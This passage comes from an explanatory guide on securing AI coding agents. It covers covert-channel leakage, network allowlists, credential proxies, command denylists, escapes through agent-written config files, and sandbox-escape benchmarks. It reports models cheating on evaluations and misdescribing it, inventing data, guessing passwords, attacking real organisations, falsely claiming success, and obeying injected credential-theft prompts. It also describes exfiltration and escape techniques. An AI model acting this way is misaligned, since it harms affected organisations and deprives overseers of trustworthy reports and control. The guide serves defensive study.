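A lesson should also identify what differed between failed and successful attempts. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system for improving how agents manage their context. The system keeps an explanation of a failure only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. For example, "The agent read the customers table before failing" would not qualify if successful agents read it too.

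Training on failures can change behaviour more lastingly. Anthropic gave an unfinished version of its Claude Mythos 5 model extra training that included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, and on those tasks rewarded it only for accepting failure. The company measured how readily the model argued away evidence or rules that stood in its way, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The version with extra training averaged about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, graded by a model.

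Training can also teach the wrong lesson if the environment is flawed. In some of Mythos 5's training tasks, a flaw had removed the intended solution, and the model tried alternatives such as inventing data or guessing passwords. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating. That version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. Developers should therefore remove failures caused by broken environments before training on failed runs.

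### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent what went wrong is quick and may point to a part of the trace worth checking, but the agent's answer needs checking too. Replit's agent wrongly said that nobody could restore the deleted database, and agents in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that a later section covers, falsely claimed success.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this problem in July 2026. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. A second model reviewed each run for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

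When AISI asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not a dependable record either, since it often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

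The reviewing model may have missed cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums. The tasks also required hacking, which makes the limits easier to misread than in most coding work. The rates therefore don't apply to an ordinary database repair, but the reason for checking an agent's account still does.

Anthropic learned a similar lesson after Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. In July 2026, it said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that the models had believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

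Anthropic showed the tool results from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, that judgment had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Answers also changed with the question. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to access its target, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

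Anthropic got firmer evidence from reruns. It restored Opus 4.7's conversation to a point during the model's attack on a real company's website and changed one piece of information at a time. Without changes, the model acted against the site in about 69% of reruns. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. The attack therefore seems to have depended on what the model assumed about permission. This evidence is weaker than that from a full rerun, because Anthropic restored only the conversation and, in longer continuations, used another model to invent the tool results.

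### Searching stored traces

Stored traces also let a company look for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 security-test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, it had found three incidents. By 30 July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

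To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for that search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. A log of the connections each run actually made would have been more useful than a record of its intended network settings, which would not have prevented the omission because Anthropic believed these environments were offline.

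Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in eight. The first stage could also drop a run that did harm entirely inside a private network, or one whose trace was incomplete. Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it dropped would give some idea of how much it missed.

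The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested one of its other monitors on the Mythos 5 run, in which the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it in its reasoning. Important runs are therefore worth reviewing both with and without the model's reasoning.

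### Secrets and personal data in traces

A trace can contain keys printed by a command or customer details returned by a query, and file differences can contain the same data. In the most serious of the three incidents from the first search, the runs extracted login credentials from a real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript from a different incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved.

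Automatic redaction can find keys with a recognisable format, but it may miss a password in an ordinary sentence or a name in a payment's reference field. The harness can search for the exact credentials it issued. It should replace each one with a consistent label, so that a reader can follow each key through the run. For a rerun, the harness can replace the label with a new test key.

Having a model review the traces creates another copy of the data, often at an outside provider. The traces may also contain the planted instructions that misled the first agent, and these could influence the reviewing model. The reviewer should therefore receive redacted traces where possible and have no credentials or network access of its own.

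Deleting traces quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and came to light in August, so a rule to delete everything after 90 days would have erased its trace by then. One compromise is to keep the full trace briefly under restricted access and a redacted version for longer. For the payments repair, the developer could delete the full trace after reproducing the failure from the masked row.

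## How can data leak while the sandbox holds?

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Operating systems could already keep such a program away from the customer's other files, but stopping it from passing the data it had legitimately received to the program's owner was much harder. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Leaks are also harder for the customer to notice than wrong results, because they usually leave no sign.

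The payments repair has the same problem. The agent has to read rows from the table, and an attacker could plant instructions in one row for the agent to send the other rows to an outsider. This can happen even if the kernel, container or microVM works perfectly, as long as the agent can produce some output that an outsider can observe.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Example from the payments repair |
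|---|---|---|
| Storage: the program writes something that an outsider can read | A temporary file that the program's owner checks at intervals | A file in a cache that several sandboxes share |
| Legitimate: an output the program is supposed to produce | The bill for using the program | The text of a pull request |
| Covert: a side effect that nobody intended as a message | The load on the machine, which another program can measure | The timing of requests to a package registry |

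Security researchers now usually count misused storage as a covert channel too.

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even opening a file is a call to the operating system, and another program may notice the effect. Lampson's alternative was to trust the operating system, confine every other program that the confined program calls, and let the customer decide in advance what goes into the remaining channels. The operating system might have to slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity to hide its real pattern of disk use. Because that could be inefficient, Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

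According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Hiding all timing would require giving each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, and even then, people could check the time outside the system. There may also be no bug to fix, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*.

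### How many requests does a leak need?

Code in a sandbox that can contact only a package registry can still leak data through its choice of packages. If it requests one of two packages to signal a zero or a one, anyone who can see the requests can reconstruct a 256-bit key from 256 of them. With 1,024 packages to choose from, each request carries 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough. If a permitted site accepts free text, the whole 32-byte key fits into one request.

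Limiting destinations therefore doesn't by itself limit disclosure, but it does limit who can receive the data. In the registry example, the recipient would need access to the registry's logs or to data the registry publishes, such as download counts.

Limits on volume protect a large table much better than a key. Five million payment rows of 100 bytes each contain four billion bits. At one bit per request and one request per second, sending the key takes just over four minutes and sending the table takes about 127 years. A cap on outgoing data also stops the agent from uploading the table all at once, and it rarely interferes with coding, which involves far more downloading than uploading. But installing a project's packages can take hundreds of requests, so a cap on requests low enough to protect the key would also block ordinary work.

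### Closing the network

The strictest defence is to block all outgoing traffic. *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for a sandbox product from the hosting company Vercel, describes a mode that does this and also blocks DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. Blocking DNS matters because a lookup can travel to a server run by the domain's owner, so the name being looked up can carry data to that server.

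*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) showed that code in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore could send data out through DNS even in the sandbox's network isolation mode. The security company BeyondTrust had disclosed a DNS leak in the product in March. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, Amazon told BeyondTrust that it would not issue a permanent code fix. Amazon instead clarified in its documentation that the mode permits DNS lookups, and recommended a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation.

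An empty list of permitted sites can also fail to block network access. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the tool Anthropic uses to restrict commands. The tool did not properly enforce the network block when the policy named no permitted sites. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. A supposedly closed sandbox is worth testing by attempting a connection and a DNS lookup from inside it, both of which should fail.

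Data can leave the sandbox even when the network is closed. The harness sends command output to the model provider in the next prompt, and somebody takes the finished change out of the sandbox. If the agent has copied real customers' names into a test file in that change, everyone with access to the repository can read them. The harness can search the change for known secrets, but a simple search will miss an encoded copy.

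### Allowlists enforced outside the sandbox

If a task needs a connection, the operator can permit named sites and refuse all others. The filter has to run outside the sandbox, because code with administrator rights inside could switch it off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes Vercel's filter, which runs on the host. It reads the site name at the start of each encrypted connection, compares it with the allowlist and normally leaves the rest encrypted. Vercel allows unrestricted internet access by default, so the developer has to turn the restriction on. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar allowlist for its sandboxes.

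Podala Narasimha proposes letting agents on Kubernetes connect only to DNS, the gateway to their tools and one address for the model. The separate sandboxes that run generated code usually get no outside access. The rules use site names because the sites' IP addresses change. Vercel warns that allowing a range of IP addresses bypasses its rules for individual sites and, if the policy names no sites, leaves DNS lookups unrestricted.

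An allowlist stops the agent from sending payment rows directly to an unknown server, but many permitted sites accept uploads. If the developer permits a code-hosting site so the agent can read a library, the agent may also be able to post an issue or push files there. Removing the developer's login from the sandbox does not fully prevent this, because injected instructions can include a login for the attacker's account.

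Vercel's firewall can decrypt traffic to selected sites and allow only certain paths and types of request, such as downloads but not posts. The developer has to end the list of rules with one that rejects everything else, because a request that matches no rule goes through unchanged. Even a permitted download request can carry a little data out in its URL.

Shared hosting creates another gap. One provider may serve many sites from the same machines, and the site name at the start of a connection can differ from the one in the encrypted request, so the request may reach a site that the developer did not permit. Many providers reject such mismatches, but Vercel's firewall does not check for them by default. Vercel recommends permitting only sites that don't share infrastructure with others, or having the firewall overwrite the name inside the request.

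### The flaw AIR found in Vercel Sandbox

On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported that code in Vercel Sandbox could get data past the allowlist. Smalley (2026) writes in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a weakness involving digital certificates, which prove a site's identity, could let an approved server pass data to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so its traffic looked legitimate.

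The flaw had not been fixed when Smalley's article appeared the next day. AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, and the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time. Blocking all traffic should avoid the problem, since no approved server would be available to pass the data on. Customers who need a connection can still approve fewer sites and keep valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

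Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that Vercel invited researchers to attack the firewall from 18 August to 1 September, offering up to $50,000 per flaw. AIR published its finding about six weeks after the contest was due to end, so surviving two weeks of invited attacks is not strong evidence that a filter is sound.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of software packages, so the sandbox doesn't have to contact the public registry. If the mirror is read-only, the agent cannot publish a package containing customers' details. The operator can also scan packages before adding them.

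How much the mirror leaks depends on how it gets its packages. A mirror that the operator fills in advance can answer requests without contacting an outside server. Many mirrors instead fetch missing packages on request, which passes each package's name to the outside registry. The agent can then send information out through the names it requests, as in the 256-request example.

The mirror also needs protection. Under Lampson's rule, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. A mirror with internet access and an exploitable flaw can become a relay, as the package service did in the OpenAI incident. Sandboxes that share a mirror should not be able to write to it, and the mirror should be able to contact only the registries it copies from.

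Tuttle suggests letting the sandbox reach the package registry only during a trusted set-up stage and removing that access before generated code runs. This leaves less time for a leak, but packages often run their own installation scripts, which could send data out during set-up. The developer should therefore install packages before putting any payment records or keys in the sandbox.

### Credentials the agent never sees

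If a key is in a file or environment variable, any program in the sandbox with permission to read it can copy it. Tuttle notes that an attacker could keep using the copy long after the sandbox has stopped. A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the key on the host and adding it to requests for a particular site after they leave the sandbox. SideKernel, the Mac sandbox, handles Claude's login this way.

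The agent cannot send anyone a key it has never had, but it can still use the key's permissions through the proxy. If the key allows deleting repositories, the agent may be able to delete one. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing a key with fewer permissions and having the proxy add it only to certain types of request.

A proxy also has to support the protocol in use. Vercel's proxy cannot add credentials to PostgreSQL connections, so an agent using its sandbox for the payments repair would need the password for the disposable database, and that password should not work anywhere else.

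A flaw in Docker Sandboxes shows how a proxy can itself expose a key. Developers can install kits, packaged agent configurations that specify which sites should receive each key. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker recorded which sites the developer had approved but did not check that record when sending a key. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a kit the developer had approved once could therefore send a real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker.

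According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), a later update to the kit could redirect the key without a new prompt. Docker logged the connection as allowed but recorded nothing about the key, and the approval remained in force after the developer deleted the sandbox. Version 0.43.0 introduced the flaw on 15 September 2026, and version 0.55.0 fixed it on 30 November. No attacks were reported, and Kennedy tested only a dummy Anthropic key on a local machine. Since the log would not show a theft, developers who used third-party kits with an affected version would be prudent to replace their keys as well as update.

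### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Sometimes the agent has to hold a credential. Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived tokens that specify the one service that may accept them. A gateway can also exchange the token of the user who assigned the task for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. The service then permits only what both are allowed to do.

A stolen token of this kind doesn't work at other services and soon expires, but until then the thief can do whatever the token permits. A 15-minute token would still be valid after the four minutes needed to send a 256-bit key one bit at a time, and the thief would keep any data read in the remaining time.

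### Keeping secrets out of the environment

Podala Narasimha adopts a rule of thumb that Willison popularised and Meta developed further. Serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one greatly limits what an attacker can do.

For the payments repair, sensitive data is often easier to remove than text from strangers or a route out of the sandbox. Masked data is enough for most tests, but an agent that reads real rows has to read text from strangers, and somebody eventually has to take its work out. If a secret is not in the sandbox, the developer does not need to find every channel through which it could leak.

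This defence depends on the developer knowing where the secrets are, including any in git's history or in free-text fields. Some confidential material also has to stay, because an agent can't repair a company's private source code without reading it. A company that must keep its code secret therefore still needs the other defences and has to decide whether to trust the model provider.

### Lists of forbidden commands

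Developers also try to protect files by giving the harness a denylist of commands to refuse. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 of these lists from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Their tool, ShellSieve, has a model read the documentation for commands on a standard Linux system and propose ways to use each one to read, write, create, delete or copy a file, or to change its permissions or owner. ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox to check whether it has the intended effect.

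Chen and Lin call a list of blocked commands fragile for an operation if it blocks one command that performs the operation but misses another. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it were fragile. One project's list blocked six common commands for displaying files that hold secrets, but ordinary tools for copying and comparing files could still display them. A list would need 217 more entries on average to cover every command that can read a file.

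Developers miss some commands because few people use them. They may deliberately leave others off their lists because those commands have legitimate uses. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for those that could perform only one. Finding the gaps takes little time or money, since the whole study took three hours and $25 of model use.

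The percentages may overstate how often lists fail to do what their writers intended. Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from its entries, so they treated a list that blocks a programming language as an attempt to block every file operation the language can perform. ShellSieve also probably missed some bypasses, which would make the percentages too low. About 95% of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but fragility was also common in better-known projects. The study did not test network commands, so it gives no failure rate for lists meant to stop uploads. Those lists probably have the same weakness, because many programs can open a connection.

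A denylist can catch an accident, such as an agent using the usual command to delete the wrong directory. Restricting access in the kernel or leaving a file out of the sandbox protects the file better against an attacker, because those measures work regardless of which command the agent uses.

### What restricting the network costs

Tuttle says that cutting off a sandbox's network access completely makes many tasks impractical, because agents need to install packages, query databases and call other services. This is plausible, but Tuttle gives no figures, and Vercel sells selective network access, the alternative. There seems to be little research on network controls for agents, since Rashidi placed only one of the survey's 39 papers in that category.

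Coding benchmarks give only a rough idea of how much worse agents perform without a network connection. The 14-point drop that Jain's team measured on SWE-bench Pro reflects the loss of published fixes as well as the loss of packages and documentation. CAISI's offline tests suggest that agents can still do a good deal of repair work if everything they need is already installed. Performance probably drops more when the agent has to choose a new library or use a service whose interface changed after the model was trained.

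A company can measure how many more tasks fail under the network restriction by running the same past tasks with and without it, several times each. The log of refused connections would show whether the additional failures came from missing packages, missing documentation or something else. Adding one documentation site to the allowlist may prevent most of them.

For the payments repair, the developer can change the restrictions as the work proceeds. Both Vercel and Cloudflare allow this without restarting the sandbox.

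| Stage | What commands in the sandbox can contact | Data and credentials in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The package mirror | Source code and lock files, but no payment rows or keys |
| Repair | The disposable database | Masked rows and a password for that database only |
| Hand-over | Nothing | The finished script, which the harness copies out for a separate system to submit |

If the agent needs another package during the repair, the developer can install it in a fresh sandbox that contains no payment rows, close the network again and then connect the database. This takes longer than reopening the network in the existing sandbox, but no code in the sandbox has access to the payment rows and the package mirror at the same time.

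## How can an agent's files cause harm outside an intact sandbox?

Suppose the agent repairs the payments migration in a sandbox that lets it write only inside the project directory. One of the rows it reads contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it by saving a small editor settings file next to the script, which the sandbox permits. When the developer opens the project to look at the repair, the editor reads the settings and runs a command they contain. The editor runs outside the sandbox, so the command has all the developer's permissions and can read the old configuration file with the production password. The agent's own process never left the sandbox, and the kernel never received a request it should have refused.

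A sandbox doesn't control what other programs later do with the files an agent writes, and development tools run project files by design. Editors start tasks that a project defines, Git can launch helper programs named in a repository's settings, and build tools run whatever scripts they find. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) points out that it is no longer safe to assume that a person wrote these files and a colleague reviewed them.

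The program that reads the file can also be another agent. Coding agents load standing instructions from the project when they start, and some keep a memory between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in either place is loaded again every time the agent starts. If a later session has wider permissions than the one that wrote the file, the same instruction can do more damage.

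### Pillar Security's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems. In July 2026 they began publishing seven ways to get past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor.

| Product | What the agent used | Why it worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python interpreter in a project's virtual environment | An editor extension ran it outside the sandbox while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
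| Cursor | Git's settings for a repository | Rules based on file paths did not recognise them, and the Git extension then ran a helper program | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings, which name commands to run at set points in an agent's work | Cursor ran those commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Editor task settings | The editor later ran the task by itself | Google lowered the severity |
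| Antigravity | Features of macOS | The sandbox policy allowed everything it did not forbid | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on the list of safe commands | Codex checked the command's name but not its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The Docker service on the host | Sandboxed agents could contact it, and it could do work they were not allowed to do | Fixed |

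Cohen and colleagues identify four failure modes behind these findings. Denylists cannot cover everything an operating system offers, as in the macOS case. Project configuration is often code, which explains the first four rows. Lists of safe commands identify commands by name, although a command's options can change what it does. Privileged services on the host, such as Docker, run outside the sandbox.

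According to the series' summary, the agent in almost every case only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. Only the first four rows clearly fit that description. The Docker and Git-command flaws are closer to ordinary mistakes about what a sandboxed agent may contact or run without approval.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. It lowered their severity because an attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing planted instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either vulnerability. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk these agents introduce.

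Google's condition makes an attack less likely, since the developer has to open the hostile project and the model has to follow the instructions in it. But developers often open strangers' code, and the condition doesn't reduce the damage if the attack works. OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty for the Codex flaw, which presumably also depended on misleading the agent.

Pillar has a commercial reason to stress the problem. The post introducing the series also promotes a product that records which files an agent wrote and which host programs then read them. But the vendors' patches and the bounty are good evidence that the individual flaws were real. The overview gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a current model would follow such an instruction.

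### Projects that acted before the user trusted them

A hostile project can use the same kind of file without an agent's help. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before working in it, but *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws that made this question come too late. When a user opened a cloned repository, its hooks, tool-server settings or environment variables could run commands or send the user's Anthropic key to an attacker.

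Rashidi describes two of these flaws in detail. One, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, let a project run code before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. The other allowed the key theft mentioned in the first section. It scored 7.5 and remained until version 2.0.65.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had consented. In the most direct case, before asking for consent, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran a hook that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

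This protects a user who answers "no". It does less against a file that an agent adds later, because the user has already accepted the folder. A product could show the prompt again whenever those settings change, but that would add to the prompts that users already approve without much thought.

### From a 2025 study to Pwn2Own

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight unnamed coding agents and found 15 security issues. By combining these, they could run any command on the user's machine with five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on it with four, all without the user's approval. The attacks could start when the agent read a web page or a public bug report.

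Two of the weaknesses involved configuration files. One agent kept its approval setting inside the project, so an injected instruction could make the agent switch off its own approval prompts. Another kept the start-up commands for its tool servers there and could replace them. Lee and colleagues also found that all eight agents loaded instruction files from the project, seven of them without telling the user.

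By publication, vendors had fixed two of the issues and given them public vulnerability numbers. They dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user had started the chain of events by fetching the page or cloning the repository.

That attitude had shifted by May 2026, when the security contest Pwn2Own Berlin included a category for coding agents. To win a prize, contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a repository or a web page, during ordinary use of the agent, a route that vendors had called intended behaviour a year earlier. Rashidi notes that the rules excluded attacks that only changed what a model wrote and attacks that needed the user to turn permissions off.

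Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 tried to exploit Codex five times. Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that Compass Security won $40,000 on the opening day with a single flaw in how Codex handled special character sequences. Another team ran out of time, and a third used a flaw that OpenAI already knew about. Childs also records a successful attack on Codex on the second day and two on Cursor, and Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists one more on Codex on the last day. Attacks on Claude Code also succeeded, but at least two relied fully or partly on known flaws.

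These counts don't show which product is safest, because each product drew a different number of attempts and the order of entries affects who gets credit for a flaw. Accounts of the flaws also differ. Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* (2026) reports that the three winning Codex attacks used different techniques. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), whose author helped disclose some of the flaws to vendors, calls the Codex bugs similar. Trend Micro organises the contest, so its account is probably better informed.

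Trend Micro attributes the problems in all three products to developer tools that have gained too many powers over the years and to agents that ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Technical details were still confidential when Trend Micro wrote, so it is unclear how many of the winning attacks used files that a host program later ran. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* keeps the category for the next contest.

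When Lee and colleagues tested these products, several agents relied mainly on approval prompts and on checking the text of each command. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can now enforce limits through the operating system. An injected command is therefore more likely to run inside a sandbox, which makes files that run outside it more useful to an attacker. Some agents still have weak command checks. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) links to a July 2026 report of a flaw in 10 of 11 open-source agents, whose filters interpreted commands differently from the shell that ran them.

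### The Claude Cowork dispute

People also disagree about what counts as an escape. On 1 July 2026 the security company Armadin published an attack on the Windows version of Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how it worked. A service on the Windows host passes commands into the virtual machine, but only from a program signed by Anthropic. Armadin ran its own code inside that signed program. Because the service did not check two settings in the requests it received, Armadin could then run commands as administrator in the virtual machine and turn off its network restrictions.

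Armadin had reported this on 20 March. Anthropic answered four days later that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

If an escape means gaining access that the sandbox was meant to prevent, Anthropic has a good argument as far as the user's files are concerned. Cowork's virtual machine is meant to protect the computer from Claude. Armadin's attack starts on the computer and moves into the virtual machine, and code running on the computer as the user can usually read the user's files already. Armadin did break out of a smaller sandbox inside the virtual machine, but that left it in the virtual machine, not on Windows.

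Armadin's attack still removed the network restrictions, which are part of the containment. It also gave an intruder a place to work that a company's security software has trouble monitoring, which matters to companies whose staff have Cowork installed but don't use it. Armadin recommends that these companies uninstall Claude Desktop. Armadin sells a platform that simulates attacks, so it benefits from such publicity.

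A flaw can receive a public vulnerability number even if exploiting it requires access to the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw that a local user could exploit in the same Windows service. The service ran with the highest Windows privileges and did not properly check where it was creating files. Version 1.3834.0 fixed the flaw. The two cases were probably treated differently because this flaw could give an ordinary user more power over the host, whereas Armadin's attack gave more power only inside the virtual machine.

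In a third case, researchers at Accomplish AI showed on 23 July that Claude could escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac, which is supposed to contain it, and read the user's private keys and cloud credentials. They used a kernel flaw to become administrator inside the virtual machine, where a shared directory gave access to the rest of the Mac's disk. Anthropic had written that only the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder were visible from the virtual machine.

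This was an escape, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default, which avoids the problem, but existing desktop installations can still run them locally. A vendor's label is therefore a poor guide to a report's severity. Comparing the attacker's access before and after the attack is more useful.

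### Keeping agent-written files from running on the host

The most direct fix is to make sensitive configuration read-only for the agent, including editor tasks, hooks, Git settings, tool-server settings and the agent's own approval rules. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval before an agent changes any file that can trigger a command on the host. They also suggest running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, so that an editor extension can't do more with a file than the agent can.

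A list of protected paths, like a list of forbidden commands, can be incomplete. Cursor's rules missed Git settings because they matched only a particular path, and any new editor extension may bring a configuration file that nobody has added to the list. The list also can't cover the code the agent is supposed to write, such as a test, a build script or the payments migration, which somebody will run.

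For a narrow task, listing the files that may leave the sandbox is safer. The payments repair should change one migration script and perhaps one test, so the harness can export those two files and discard everything else. This would have kept the editor settings in the opening example inside the sandbox, even if nobody knew they were dangerous. A list works less well for a large change, where nobody can predict which files the agent will need to edit.

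The harness can inspect a larger change before it leaves the sandbox, provided the agent works on a separate copy. If the project directory is shared live with the host, an editor may react to a new file before any check has run. On a single machine, the YoloFS file system allows time for inspection by holding back an agent's changes until the user commits them.

An inspection should:

- compare the agent's copy with the original from outside the sandbox, using a program that does not load the project's settings;
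- include hidden files and those Git ignores;
- flag configuration that can start a program, links that point outside the project, and files that have become executable;
- transfer the accepted changes as a patch to a fresh clone, which leaves Git's own settings and any virtual environment behind.

Even a Git command that only lists changes can start a helper program if the repository's settings name one, so the harness should not run Git with the agent's copy of those settings. The developer can rebuild the virtual environment from the lock file, after checking whether the agent changed that file too.

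None of these checks can detect a harmful script that looks ordinary, so the developer can open and test the result in a second sandbox, with the editor's extensions running there too. If an unnoticed task starts when the project opens, it will have no access to private keys, the production password or the host's Docker service. The second sandbox should be new, because the first may contain altered tools. Using a second sandbox is less convenient, but an editor's built-in safe mode may not be an adequate substitute. One of Pillar's two Antigravity findings was a way to bypass its Secure Mode setting.

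Build systems need similar treatment, because many run a project's scripts as soon as a pull request arrives. If the build machine holds the key for deploying to production, a changed build script can read it before anyone reviews the change. The build should run in a disposable environment without production credentials. The separate system that deploys approved changes must also keep its instructions where the agent's pull request cannot change them.

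An agent can also send requests directly to host services such as Docker, and inspecting files will not reveal those requests. The sandbox has to block access to these services unless the task requires it.

### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

Reviewers can easily spot a file that doesn't belong in a change. They should question an editor task in a pull request about a currency column, even if they don't know what the task does. In *Last Week in AppSec for 26 February 2026* (2026), Checkmarx, which sells security tools, advises reviewers to treat configuration changes as strictly as code. It also suggests a warning whenever Git brings in changes to common tool settings, so that developers can inspect them before starting those tools. The warning would not appear when an agent writes directly to the developer's folder, because Git has not retrieved anything.

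Reviewing an agent's file can't prevent harm if the file runs before the review. Cohen and colleagues note that a host program can pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it. Even opening the project in an editor to review it may trigger a command in the file.

Some files also never appear in the review. A pull request does not show Git's own settings, and it normally leaves out a virtual environment, which can contain thousands of files. A reviewer would therefore probably not have seen the altered Python interpreter in Pillar's Cursor finding.

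People can also read a harmful instruction without recognising it. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up, but one step was to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the runs. A harmful line in a long configuration file could be just as easy to overlook.

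For the payments repair, the developer should first read the patch as plain text, in a viewer that does not load project settings. If the patch contains anything besides the migration and its test, they should find out why before opening the project in an editor.

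## How well can current models break out of a sandbox?

An agent whose container is connected to the host's Docker service can read any file on the machine if the model notices the connection and knows how to use it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models manage this and 17 other escapes, using SandboxEscapeBench, a joint benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI. In the Docker task, 12 of the 13 models in the full results escaped on all five tries, and the other, GPT-5-nano, escaped on three.

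### A container inside a virtual machine

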